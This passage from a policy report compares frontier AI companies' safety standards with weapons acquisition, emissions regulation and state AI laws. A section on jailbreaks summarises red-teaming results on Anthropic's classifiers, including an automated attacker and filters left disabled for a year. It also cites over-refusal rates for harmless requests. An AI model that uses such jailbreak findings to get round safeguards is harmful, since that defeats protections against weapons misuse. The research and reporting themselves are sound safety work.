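The typical miss combines the two kinds of error by taking the square root of the sum of the squared spread and the squared average shortfall. The last column assumes that the standards follow a bell curve.

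In this example, the typical error is smallest when the standard is written a year before launch, which is roughly what Anthropic's deadline was meant to achieve. But the standard is always more likely to be sufficient if it is written earlier. Early standards are often far too strict, though a company can correct that later by publishing evidence that less is enough. Late estimates are almost always too lenient, and they look reliable because they are so consistent.

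Reducing the pressure helps more than changing the date. If the author at launch aimed only 5 points short, the typical miss would fall from 27 to 11, lower than at any other time in the table. A rule shared by all the leading companies could relieve some of the pressure, because none of them would lose ground by obeying it. OpenAI proposed such a rule around the start of December, with thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal left open exactly where the first threshold lies and how to pass it.

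A company can also write different parts of a requirement at different times. Choosing how to isolate Astra required knowledge from August 2026, but deciding what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable depended on that knowledge much less. When OpenAI defined severe harm in April 2025, it could also have stated the highest acceptable chance of such harm with safeguards in place, then chosen the safeguards after seeing the model.

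## Weapons programmes that began without fixed requirements

The Pentagon left weapons requirements open two decades before any AI company tried it. In May 2003 its preferred strategy became "evolutionary acquisition", which means giving troops a useful first version of a weapon quickly and improving it later. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System* (2003) describes two ways to do this.

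In spiral development, officials know roughly what they want a weapon to do, but not its final requirements. Troops use the first version, and the requirements for the next depend on their feedback and on advances in technology. In incremental development, officials know the final requirement from the start and meet it in stages as technology matures.

Suppose the Army wants a radar for a drone. Under incremental development it might require a final range of 200 kilometres and plan versions that reach 80, 140 and 200. Under spiral development it would field the 80-kilometre version first. If pilots then found they could see far enough but couldn't tell a truck from a tank, the Army would ask for a sharper picture next.

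Spiral development left the final requirement open, but each version had to meet a minimum. Before developing a version, a programme needed approved key performance parameters and a baseline with minimum and desired values for cost, schedule and performance. The version's technology had to have already worked in a realistic setting. The programme also had to limit the number of prototypes and set what they had to achieve before it could build more.

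Johnson and Johnson wrote in *The Promise and Perils of Spiral Acquisition* that hardly anyone could explain how spiral development differed from earlier approaches or say where they had seen it used. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reports that a congressional committee wanted more guidance on it. According to the *Guide for Using the Incremental Commitment Model (ICM) for Systems Engineering*, Pentagon officials began holding work sessions in 2005 to clarify the idea, which led to new definitions.

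The Pentagon dropped the term in December 2008, when it replaced the 2003 instruction. The new instruction kept evolutionary acquisition but described only one method, in which a programme delivers several increments, each with mature technology and its own minimum values. This probably changed little in practice, because engineers can't build a version until somebody has defined it.

### The founding memorandum for missile defence

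Missile defence went much further than spiral development in abandoning fixed requirements. In a memorandum on January 2, 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency from an existing office and exempted its work from the ordinary requirements process. He also cancelled the requirements documents that the armed services had already written for their missile defences. The memorandum appears in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Missile Defense Roles and Responsibilities* (2022), a report that urges the Pentagon to restore the agency's original freedoms.

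Rumsfeld told the agency to field whatever had been shown to work, in limited numbers, and to improve it with later upgrades. He set no level of performance that the system had to reach before deployment, and he kept the power to deploy test equipment in an emergency. The agency's director still had to set "initial capability standards", and production decisions had to rest on credible tests. The services would write a new requirements document when they took over a finished part of the system.

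Pete Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, gave the clearest reasons for starting missile defence without fixed requirements in a November 2001 note to Rumsfeld. Under the ordinary process, the military would set firm requirements against a specified threat, and nobody could deploy the system until it met them. Aldridge thought this worked for a single weapon such as the F-22 fighter but was "less appropriate for a system of systems". Missile defence would combine many radars, interceptors and control networks that would be ready at different times. Under his proposal, known as capability-based acquisition, the developers would say what they could provide, and the Pentagon's leaders would then "decide whether this capability is worthy of deployment".

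Ronald Kadish, the general in charge of the programme, had already complained to Congress that its predecessor had rigid requirements and too little money for research, yet had to work with "near perfection" from the outset (Kadish, 2001).

The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, formally objected to the exemption. The Army also wanted to keep the usual requirements process. The Air Force secretary supported faster development but thought the agency could be flexible while working from requirements approved by the joint council. His suggestion was close to the spiral development that the Pentagon adopted for other weapons the following year. Aldridge's office left the memorandum unchanged because these proposals would have reduced the flexibility it wanted.

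In his guidance for carrying out the plan, Aldridge also decided that the parts of the system would not count as major acquisition programmes for the time being. He ordered final Selected Acquisition Reports for them, so outsiders lost the kind of record that exists for the F-35.

### Deployment and the test record

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the military to begin operating a defence against long-range missiles in 2004. The interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight attempts, and the most recent, six days before the announcement, had failed. GAO warned in April 2004 that the system's effectiveness would be largely unproven when it went on alert. By the end of that year, six interceptors were in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska.

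In the next two tests, the interceptor never left the ground. The full record of attempts to hit a target with this system up to the end of 2023 shows long runs of success and failure:

| Period | Attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 8 | 5 |
| December 2004 to February 2005 | 2 | 0 |
| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

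The total of 12 hits in 20 attempts excludes a 2007 test that the agency stopped because the target failed. This hit rate is a poor estimate of how the system would do in a war, because the agency changed the hardware over the years and knew much more about each target than it would know about an enemy's missile. In its report on 2016, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, said that the system had a limited ability to stop small numbers of simple long-range missiles, but that the office could not quantify that ability.

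The 2010 failures show how early fielding can raise costs. The agency had begun to install interceptors with a new kill vehicle, the part that strikes the warhead, before the design had hit anything in a test. Both 2010 tests of the design failed. GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of confirming by flight test that it worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. In April 2014 the agency still had to demonstrate a fix for the December 2010 failure, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Report Offers Limited Insight Into GMD Testing Options*. It did so that June. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that the costs of a planned replacement more than tripled before the Pentagon cancelled it, and that experts inside and outside the programme had warned of the problems.

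### Missing baselines and attempts to restore them

For years GAO had trouble judging how well the agency was doing. The agency planned its work in two-year blocks, and when it fell behind, it could move unfinished work and its cost into a later block. A block could then appear to stay on budget because it had delivered less. The agency set baselines for the cost, schedule and performance of most parts of the system only in 2010, under pressure from Congress.

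Auditors could then measure shortfalls. Over the decade before July 2020, only 37 percent of tests took place on schedule, according to Defense Daily's coverage of that year's GAO audit. GAO found that in fiscal 2020 the agency delivered 62 percent of the interceptors it had planned and carried out two of nine planned tests. Breaking Defense reported that the agency missed its goals again in 2022, by which time it had spent more than $194 billion since 2002. These figures compare the agency's results with its own plans, so they show that its schedules were optimistic but not whether the defence is strong enough.

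The Pentagon took back some of the agency's freedom in 2020. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2021) reports that an under secretary now decides whether a major programme may move to its next phase, instead of the agency's director, and that the agency must obtain independent cost estimates. But the agency could still write its own detailed operational requirements, and GAO warned that this might lead to expensive design changes if those requirements did not meet the troops' needs.

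The Pentagon's research office rejected GAO's advice on this point, though other parts of the department agreed with it. In March 2023 the joint council approved a first list of missile defence priorities. A new charter for the agency in April 2025 gave military users a way to add detail to that list. But by June 2026, two of GAO's three recommendations remained open. An official at US Space Command told GAO that work on the users' procedure had stopped when the department announced its acquisition reforms and Golden Dome, President Trump's planned national missile shield.

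Satellites meant to detect and track missiles have drawn similar complaints. The Space Development Agency (SDA) buys them in batches and awards new contracts every two years, regardless of how earlier satellites performed, according to SmallSat News (2026). GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the Pentagon had overestimated the readiness of critical parts, including the spacecraft. Military commanders told GAO that they had "insufficient insight" into how SDA sets requirements or whether the satellites would meet their needs. Spiral development, which buying in batches resembles, depends on learning from each round of use. An agency gives up much of that benefit if it orders the next batch without regard to how the last one performed.

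Golden Dome may repeat the arrangement of 2002 on a larger scale. At a 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, a senator noted that the programme's manager had received "extraordinary authorities". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget* reports that lawmakers complained the Pentagon had not given them the programme's cost, schedule, performance measures or final design. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office put the cost at up to $1.2 trillion, against a White House estimate of $175 billion. The office had to base its estimate on the capabilities listed in Trump's executive order because the administration had published no design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

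### Whether such a system can fail

Critics saw the main difficulty within months of Rumsfeld's memorandum. The watchdog group POGO argued that the Pentagon now considered any missile defence better than none. POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* quotes Thomas Christie, then head of the test office, as saying there were "no hard and fast requirements" for measuring the system's effectiveness.

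Eight tests failed, but no number of misses could oblige the Pentagon to conclude that the system wasn't good enough to deploy, because nobody had defined "good enough" in advance. Five hits in eight attempts could have counted as either a pass or a fail. Kadish acknowledged the problem in 2002, when he said the country had no chance of intercepting a missile and that someone would have to judge "whether anything greater than zero is useful".

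Aldridge defended this freedom from fixed requirements with an example. An ordinary requirement might forbid deployment until the system could engage ten missiles in five minutes with a 0.95 chance of destroying each. If Kadish could offer eight missiles in six minutes with a 0.9 chance, leaders might reasonably accept that. Against ten missiles, the first system would let through an average of 0.5 and the second 2.8. Leaders might still be right to accept the weaker system, since without it all ten would arrive. But they would need to know these figures, and a programme with a target of 0.95 has to measure its system's actual chance of destroying a missile.

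The defenders' best point is that a partial defence now can be worth more than a complete one later. Suppose an attack is equally likely in each of the next ten years. One defence stops half of all attacks and is ready at the start of year three, while another stops 95 percent but isn't ready until the start of year nine. The first has a 40 percent chance of stopping the attack (8 × 0.5 ÷ 10) and the second only 19 percent (2 × 0.95 ÷ 10). The case for the early version is stronger if it can be improved later without delaying the better one.

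The same calculation also gives a minimum. If the country can afford only one of these defences, the early one must stop at least 24 percent of attacks to be a better choice than waiting. The numbers are invented, and a real calculation would include cost and the danger that leaders take risks because they trust a weak defence. So the argument for fielding early justifies only a lower minimum, and some minimum is still needed.

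Defenders can now also cite results from combat. The agency's director, Collins (2026), told Congress that its systems had saved thousands of lives in the past year. This is important evidence that missile defence can work, but it comes from attacks on troops and allies abroad. Nobody has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the interceptors in Alaska have never been used in war. Some of the regional systems also date from the 1990s, when they still had ordinary requirements.

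### An open final requirement and a missing minimum

For missile defence, the Pentagon departed from normal practice in two ways. It left the final requirement open and set no minimum for fielding. Other programmes made only one of these choices or neither, so they help to show which choice caused the harm.

| | Minimum before fielding | No effective minimum before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Final requirement fixed** | Incremental development | The Sergeant York gun |
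| **Final requirement open** | Spiral development as defined in 2003 | Defence against long-range missiles from 2002 |

The US Army began developing the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1978. The gun had fixed requirements, but they were of little use because the Army could start production without showing that the gun met them. The Army ordered 146 of the guns in 1982 and 1983 without adequate realistic tests, even though the prototype's radar was unreliable. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1985 after spending more than $1 billion, as POGO recounts.

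THAAD, which defends against shorter-range missiles, missed its target in its first six attempts, between 1995 and 1999. Its developers then redesigned it and did not resume flight tests until 2005. After 2002 it came under the same exemption as the interceptors in Alaska, yet it hit its target in all 16 attempts between 2006 and 2019. The Army did not formally accept the first two batteries until 2012, with conditions. THAAD's targets are slower and easier to hit, which probably explains part of the difference. But its developers also had years to correct the design, while the long-range system had a presidential deadline.

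These cases suggest that the lack of a minimum requirement caused most of the direct damage. Requiring a new kill vehicle to hit a target before installation would have prevented much of the expense after 2010, and the agency could have followed that rule without knowing what missile defence should look like in 2030. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) similarly attributes some delays to overly prescriptive requirements and recommends that programmes start from broad needs, but it also recommends a first version with a defined set of capabilities and mature technology. Of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast track between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology.

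Leaving the final requirement open also did some harm. Officials normally derive a minimum from what the finished weapon is for, and without a final requirement the agency found it easier to treat whatever it had as useful. The open requirement also gave military users less say over the design. Some of the trouble had nothing to do with requirements. Hitting a warhead in space is extremely hard, and the F-35 ran late even though it had a full set of requirements.

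OpenAI's halt rule for Critical models is closer to spiral development than to missile defence, because it leaves the requirement open but settles what happens in the meantime. The defenders' argument is also weaker for AI companies. An enemy's missiles exist whether or not the United States builds interceptors, so even a poor interceptor may reduce the danger. But a company that trains a dangerous model with poor safeguards adds to the danger, and it can avoid doing so by waiting.

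## Whether a target should be within reach

Missile defence went wrong partly because nobody set a minimum. Anthropic's early policy did set minimums, but some of its staff did not expect to meet them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, concluded that a company should set itself definite goals that are within reach.

Karnofsky argues that people work hard toward a public goal when they think they can reach it. If it looks hopeless, they plan badly and look for a way to interpret the text that they can satisfy. He therefore thinks a company's own goals should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning still worth reaching if circumstances change. The measures needed to keep the risk low belong in a separate set of recommendations for the whole industry. He calls a goal that works a "forcing function" because it pushes many departments to do work they would otherwise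 put off.

He also wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", because he expects a backlash against costly safety rules that achieve little, not because he values profit for its own sake. Someone who would rather see a company stop than continue unsafely will reject that starting point, but could still accept what he says about motivation.

### Jailbreaks, security and ASL-4

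Karnofsky's evidence comes from Anthropic's experience under the old policy. He counts resistance to jailbreaks as a partial success. The policy led researchers to prioritize classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It then led teams with different bosses and priorities to run the classifiers in production, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and extend the classifiers to partners' platforms. He doubts that Anthropic would have done all this without the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort.

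Anthropic has published several measurements of the result. In the first test, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two later versions:

| Measure | First generation, 2025 | Second generation, January 2026 |
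|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4.4 percent, against 86 percent without classifiers | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | One, in a public bug bounty | None in 1,700 hours |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7 percent | About 1 percent |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05 percent |

The tests used different attackers and questions, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but the fall in cost is impressive. A universal jailbreak is the hardest kind to find, and an attacker with only a few questions could look for a separate jailbreak for each.

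Anthropic (2026) reports that its automated attacker matched or beat the best human bounty submission on all 24 combinations of question and classifier it tried. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can now find weaknesses much faster, but so could an outsider who built a similar system.

None of these tests could reveal that the classifiers were switched off somewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it conceded that a malicious person could probably have got a job with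 one of its vendors during those months and would then not have needed a jailbreak. Anthropic had pursued an achievable goal and done well on what it measured, but still left a large gap in where the classifiers ran.

The jailbreak case also fits Karnofsky's argument poorly because Anthropic based this goal on the danger, not on what was achievable. It set the requirement in 2023, when no company had a dependable defence against jailbreaks, and it derived the ASL-4 requirement the same way. Karnofsky says only that the goal "turned out" to be achievable. If Anthropic had limited itself to goals its staff thought they could reach, it might have picked an easier one. It softened the test in 2024, but the test was still hard to meet.

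He considers the effect on security mixed. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to expand its security work and limit how much data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy something as large as a model's weights. But he worries that this took effort away from dull improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. The employees' disagreement about insiders was also unhelpful, because the easier reading of the standard was not very ambitious and the harder one was, in his view, out of reach.

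His example of failure is the preparation for ASL-4. The urgency of the ASL-3 work had gone, and the company seemed to have two choices. It could try "Hail Marys", long-shot projects that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

This fits Karnofsky's theory, but Anthropic had never specified ASL-4 in detail. He calls its goals "daunting and abstract", and either quality could have reduced people's motivation. A precise but very difficult standard might have produced better work.

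### From hard goals to impossible ones

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1960s. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the leading theory of goal-setting, reviewed the evidence in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). People with harder goals performed better than people with easier ones, by 0.52 to 0.82 standard deviations across several meta-analyses. People with specific, hard goals also did better than people told to do their best, by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. At 0.8, the average person with the hard goal does better than about 79 percent of the comparison group. Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011) found that groups with specific, difficult goals had the same 0.80 advantage over groups with vague ones.

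In this research, a "hard" goal is often one that only about a tenth of people reach. Most participants therefore miss the goals that motivate them most, so a company that meets nearly all its goals may be setting them too low.

Harder goals stop improving performance at the limit of people's ability. In a 1982 experiment with a short task, Locke found that performance rose with the goal until the goal became impossible, then levelled off. Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon (1984) found that harder goals improved the performance of technicians and engineers as long as they accepted the goals, and that performance declined only once they had rejected them. Karnofsky's claim that people must think they can reach a goal is therefore slightly too strong. They have to accept it, which is easier when it looks reachable.

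Organisations seem to respond less predictably. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) had people run a simulated business with either moderate or extremely ambitious goals. The ambitious goals did not raise average performance. A few participants did much better, but many abandoned the goal for a lower one of their own, and results varied more widely. An investor with shares in many firms might welcome a few big successes, but for safety the weak results matter more, because one badly protected model may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

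The same research bears on whether unreachable goals lead people to comply only with the letter of a requirement. Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that goals can narrow attention and encourage cheating and excessive risk. Locke and Latham replied that their critics relied too heavily on anecdotes. But an earlier experiment by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) found that people who missed a specific goal misreported their results more often than people who were only trying to do their best. Misreporting was most common among those who fell just short. Someone who is hopelessly behind has less to gain from a small lie, so keeping goals within reach may increase the temptation to misreport.

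Most of these experiments last minutes or weeks and use tasks that researchers can easily score. Anthropic's attempt to follow Karnofsky's advice is better evidence about years of work on a secure data centre.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap's first results

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on February 19, 2026. The outcomes below come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive that also keeps the goals' original wording.

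| Goal | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Report on how data retention affects safety | April 1 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1 | Anthropic considered this met by July 8 |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | May 15, then September 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
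| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | September 30 | Met |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour match its published principles | October 1 | Partly met; Anthropic retired the goal on October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks as well as all bounty participants combined | January 1, 2027 | Met October 6 |

Anthropic therefore met six of the seven goals by its own account, one of them after an extension. Several were easy, such as writing a report or starting a project, and Anthropic had been "highly confident" about those two. The jailbreak goal was a real research problem. Other large goals are still pending, including AI monitoring of all critical development work by January 2027 and most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

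Anthropic's goal about Claude's principles is a test of its pledge to avoid weakening goals because it can't meet them. The company stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data because the reviews found nothing that other checks had missed. That counts as learning in the sense used here, since the company had evidence that it could do less. But it admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended, and gave no evidence that less testing was enough. It then retired the whole goal while it thinks about better ones. Anthropic disclosed all this, but it would have felt more of the embarrassment Karnofsky relies on if it had kept the goal and marked it as missed.

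He expects that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews can replace the old threat of halting training. He compares the Roadmap's goals to a personal record, which makes a runner go faster than chasing the world record would. GovAI suggested firmer commitments, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for each goal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought little in the new policy would bind decisions about releasing models, even if Anthropic kept to all of it.

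The Roadmap also shows how quickly an estimate of what is achievable can change. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years and moved staff to more ordinary security work. By October it had built prototype environments, put some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Running a finished model in isolation is much easier than doing all research that way, so the May judgment may still hold for research. But if Anthropic had dropped the project in May because it seemed out of reach, it would have learned less.

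Karnofsky made a similar forecast about pauses in February 2026, writing that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work later that year, but this doesn't refute him, because the delays lasted only weeks and Anthropic's policy did not require its delay. The delays do suggest that slowing down hurts companies less than they fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

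### Car emissions after 1970

Some governments have deliberately set requirements beyond what an industry could do. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by as much by 1976. Government scientists had based these targets on how clean city air needed to be. Senator Edmund Muskie, the act's main author, told the Senate that Congress's job was to establish "what the public interest requires to protect the health of persons", and that it should not limit itself to what seemed feasible.

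This was a sufficient standard with a penalty of up to $10,000 per car, nearly three times the price of a typical new one. Carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. In 1972 the EPA refused their request for more time, but a federal court told it to reconsider, and it granted a year's delay in 1973. Congress delayed the standard again in 1974, the EPA did the same in 1975, and Congress rewrote the schedule in 1977.

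| Pollutant | Original deadline for a 90 percent cut | When the full limit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981, with temporary waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | From 1994, after a weaker limit of about 75 percent in 1981 |

Even the interim limits for 1975 were strict enough that most new American cars that year had a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. By the early 1980s carmakers were using converters that treated all three pollutants.

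The law worked partly because outsiders wrote it. In 1969 the carmakers had settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, so there was little reason to expect an adequate standard from the industry. The rules also covered every company that sold cars in the United States, so a company that complied did not lose ground to one that didn't. Competition helped too. Honda developed an engine that met the 1975 limits in government tests without a converter, which made it harder for American companies to insist that nobody could meet them. *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* (David Gerard and Lester Lave, 2005) stresses competitive pressure and the credibility of the regulator's threat.

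That credibility was limited, since few people believed the government would shut down the car industry. But Congress mostly postponed the deadlines and kept the emission limits, so everyone could see how far cars still were from meeting them. The law itself set the limits and deadlines, so no agency had to decide when the duty began, whereas the EPA had to decide this for hazardous air pollutants.

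Karnofsky could reply that the goal was within reach. Inventors had built catalytic devices for car exhaust in the 1950s, and engineers mainly had to make them durable and affordable. The technology was least ready for the limit on nitrogen oxides, which Congress weakened and which took the longest to come into force.

### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board set a much more ambitious target. It required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of the largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998, 5 percent by 2001 and 10 percent by 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars. The rule came from outside the industry, covered all the major competitors and carried a penalty of $5,000 for each car by which a company fell short.

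California's zero-emission vehicle mandate missed its dates by a wide margin. An expert panel reported in 1995 that suitable batteries would not be ready, and the state's Air Resources Board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. Later revisions let carmakers meet most of the 2003 requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars, and some carmakers sued. Battery-powered cars reached about a tenth of new sales in California only around 2021.

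The mandate produced some early electric cars and many cleaner petrol ones, but it is only partly responsible for today's electric cars, because much of the progress in batteries came from laptops and phones. Its credit system also moved money from lagging carmakers to leading ones. In early 2013, Tesla earned $68 million by selling credits to other carmakers and reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million. By contrast, a company that adopts a strict AI safeguard alone usually pays for it and gains nothing from rivals that don't.

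Outside rules can therefore make companies develop a technology that is nearly ready, but they can't make one appear on schedule. Both regulators responded to missed deadlines by letting companies keep selling ordinary cars. That was tolerable because pollution does its damage gradually and a late improvement still helps. But if a state steals the weights of a dangerous model, better security two years later won't get them back.

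### A target that motivates and a limit that protects

The target that best motivates people may be a poor guide to safety. In an example with invented numbers, a company's protection stands at 40, and 100 would be enough to contain the danger. Staff reach a target if they accept it, but only get to 50 if they reject it.

| Target | Chance that staff accept it | Average protection reached | Chance of reaching 100 |
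|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 59 | 0% |
| 80 | 60% | 68 | 0% |
| 100 | 15% | 57.5 | 15% |

If each extra point of protection removes the same amount of danger, the company should choose 80, which is ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky reasons this way, since he says his goal is to reduce risk on the margin. The assumption fits jailbreaks by novices fairly well, because each extra hour of difficulty makes some of them give up. It fits theft by a determined state much less well, because a state that can defeat protection of 80 gets the whole model, just as it would have at 40.

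In that case none of the three targets is much use, because even the strictest leaves an 85 percent chance of falling short. The company needs a limit, a rule that it will not train or keep such a model until protection reaches 100. Staff don't have to believe they can reach 100 soon, because the limit protects people by making the company wait. A limit that looks hopeless motivates staff poorly, but the company can also set a target of 80 for this year.

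Karnofsky's argument is therefore persuasive about targets but much weaker about limits. His worry about less careful rivals concerns who else has to obey a limit, not whether 100 is the right number. It makes sense to separate a company's goals from statements of what would be sufficient, but mere recommendations, like Anthropic's, can't serve as limits. A company can reasonably change a target when it learns more about what its staff can do, but it should loosen a limit only when it learns that the danger is smaller than it thought.

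## Outside authors, outside reviewers and enforceable promises

A company can't be relied on to keep a limit it is free to rewrite. Outsiders can write the standard, make the company explain its changes, fine it for breaking its promises, or check its claims about risk. Each measure guards against only one way the standard can drift.

### Air standards set without regard to cost

The US Clean Air Act treats how clean the air must be and how to clean it as separate questions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles. Congress told the EPA to choose limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety.

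Industry groups argued in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the agency also had to weigh the cost of compliance. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected this argument. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in his opinion that "requisite" means "sufficient, but not more than necessary", which is close to this report's definition of a sufficient standard.

Cost comes in at the next stage. The EPA uses readings from air monitors, most of them run by state and local agencies, to identify the areas that exceed a limit. Each state then writes a plan for its areas and can choose cheap measures over expensive ones. Areas with the mildest ozone problems get three years to meet the limit, and those with the worst get 20. A state that doesn't produce an adequate plan can lose federal highway money.

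This arrangement guards against drift when limits are revised, because the agency has to defend any change on health grounds, with advice from an independent scientific committee, and opponents can challenge the change in court. It also guards against drift in the trigger, since polluters don't decide whether the air exceeds the limit. Exceeding a limit leads to years of planning rather than factory closures, which may be why these standards survived while the EPA listed so few hazardous pollutants under a harsher rule.

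Compliance has lagged. Congress originally wanted most areas to meet the health limits by the mid-1970s, and extended the deadlines in 1977 and 1990. The Los Angeles region missed a 2010 deadline for an ozone limit set in 1979, and it still exceeded the 1997 limit when that deadline passed in 2024. By then the EPA had tightened the limit twice more, whereas in the eroding-goals model it would have loosened toward the region's actual pollution levels. National emissions of the six pollutants did fall by 78 percent between 1970 and 2020, and anyone can look up by how much Los Angeles still exceeds the limits.

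Cost can still influence the limit. Scientists have not found a level of ozone or fine particles below which nobody is harmed, so the head of the EPA has to decide how much harm to tolerate. In September 2011 President Obama told the agency to withdraw a stricter ozone limit it had prepared, and stressed the need to reduce regulatory burdens. The agency tightened the limit four years later. The ban on considering cost did not prevent the delay, but the administration could not lawfully justify the old limit by saying a stricter one was too expensive.

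A government could divide the work on AI in the same way by setting the highest acceptable chance of a catastrophe and letting companies choose their safeguards. It would have much weaker evidence than the EPA, which can compare illness in cleaner and dirtier cities. It would also need a rule against running a dangerous model in the meantime, because a catastrophe could happen before a 20-year plan was complete.

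### What the state laws require

American states have so far let companies set the standard themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a frontier safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights.

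The law doesn't specify how low thresholds must be or how strong safeguards must be. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company could comply with this part of the law by writing a weak framework and following it.

If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law doesn't define the term. The law also doesn't let anyone reject a justification for being unconvincing.

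The California rule works better against drift that a company doesn't announce than against drift it is willing to defend, as Anthropic's earlier revisions show. When Anthropic excluded more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it published its reasons, so the rule would have added little. But when it broadened its escape clause in October 2024, it left the change out of its changelog. If that change counted as material, the rule would have required Anthropic to justify it in public.

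Legislators did consider requiring a judgment about whether safety measures were sufficient. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar ban in June 2025. The final laws in both states omit the ban.

SB 53 became weaker in the legislature. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow first. By September 2025, legislators had dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee attributed the changes to opponents' concerns, not to evidence that less oversight was enough. Requirements written by outside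 authors can also drift toward what is achievable, which in a legislature depends on votes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's framework requirements as identical to California's, though the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state is also giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to make rules. That office may eventually require more than the current text does.

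Illinois largely copied these duties, including the 30-day rule for changes, and added the annual audit that California had dropped. The audits begin in 2028. The X Radio reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about who could conduct audits, what they should cover and how to protect confidential information.

An Illinois auditor tests whether the company "substantially complied" with the law and explains any deviations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its framework. But if the company weakens the framework before a model arrives and then follows it, the auditor will report that it complied.

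### The European rule on future tiers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and others. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign.

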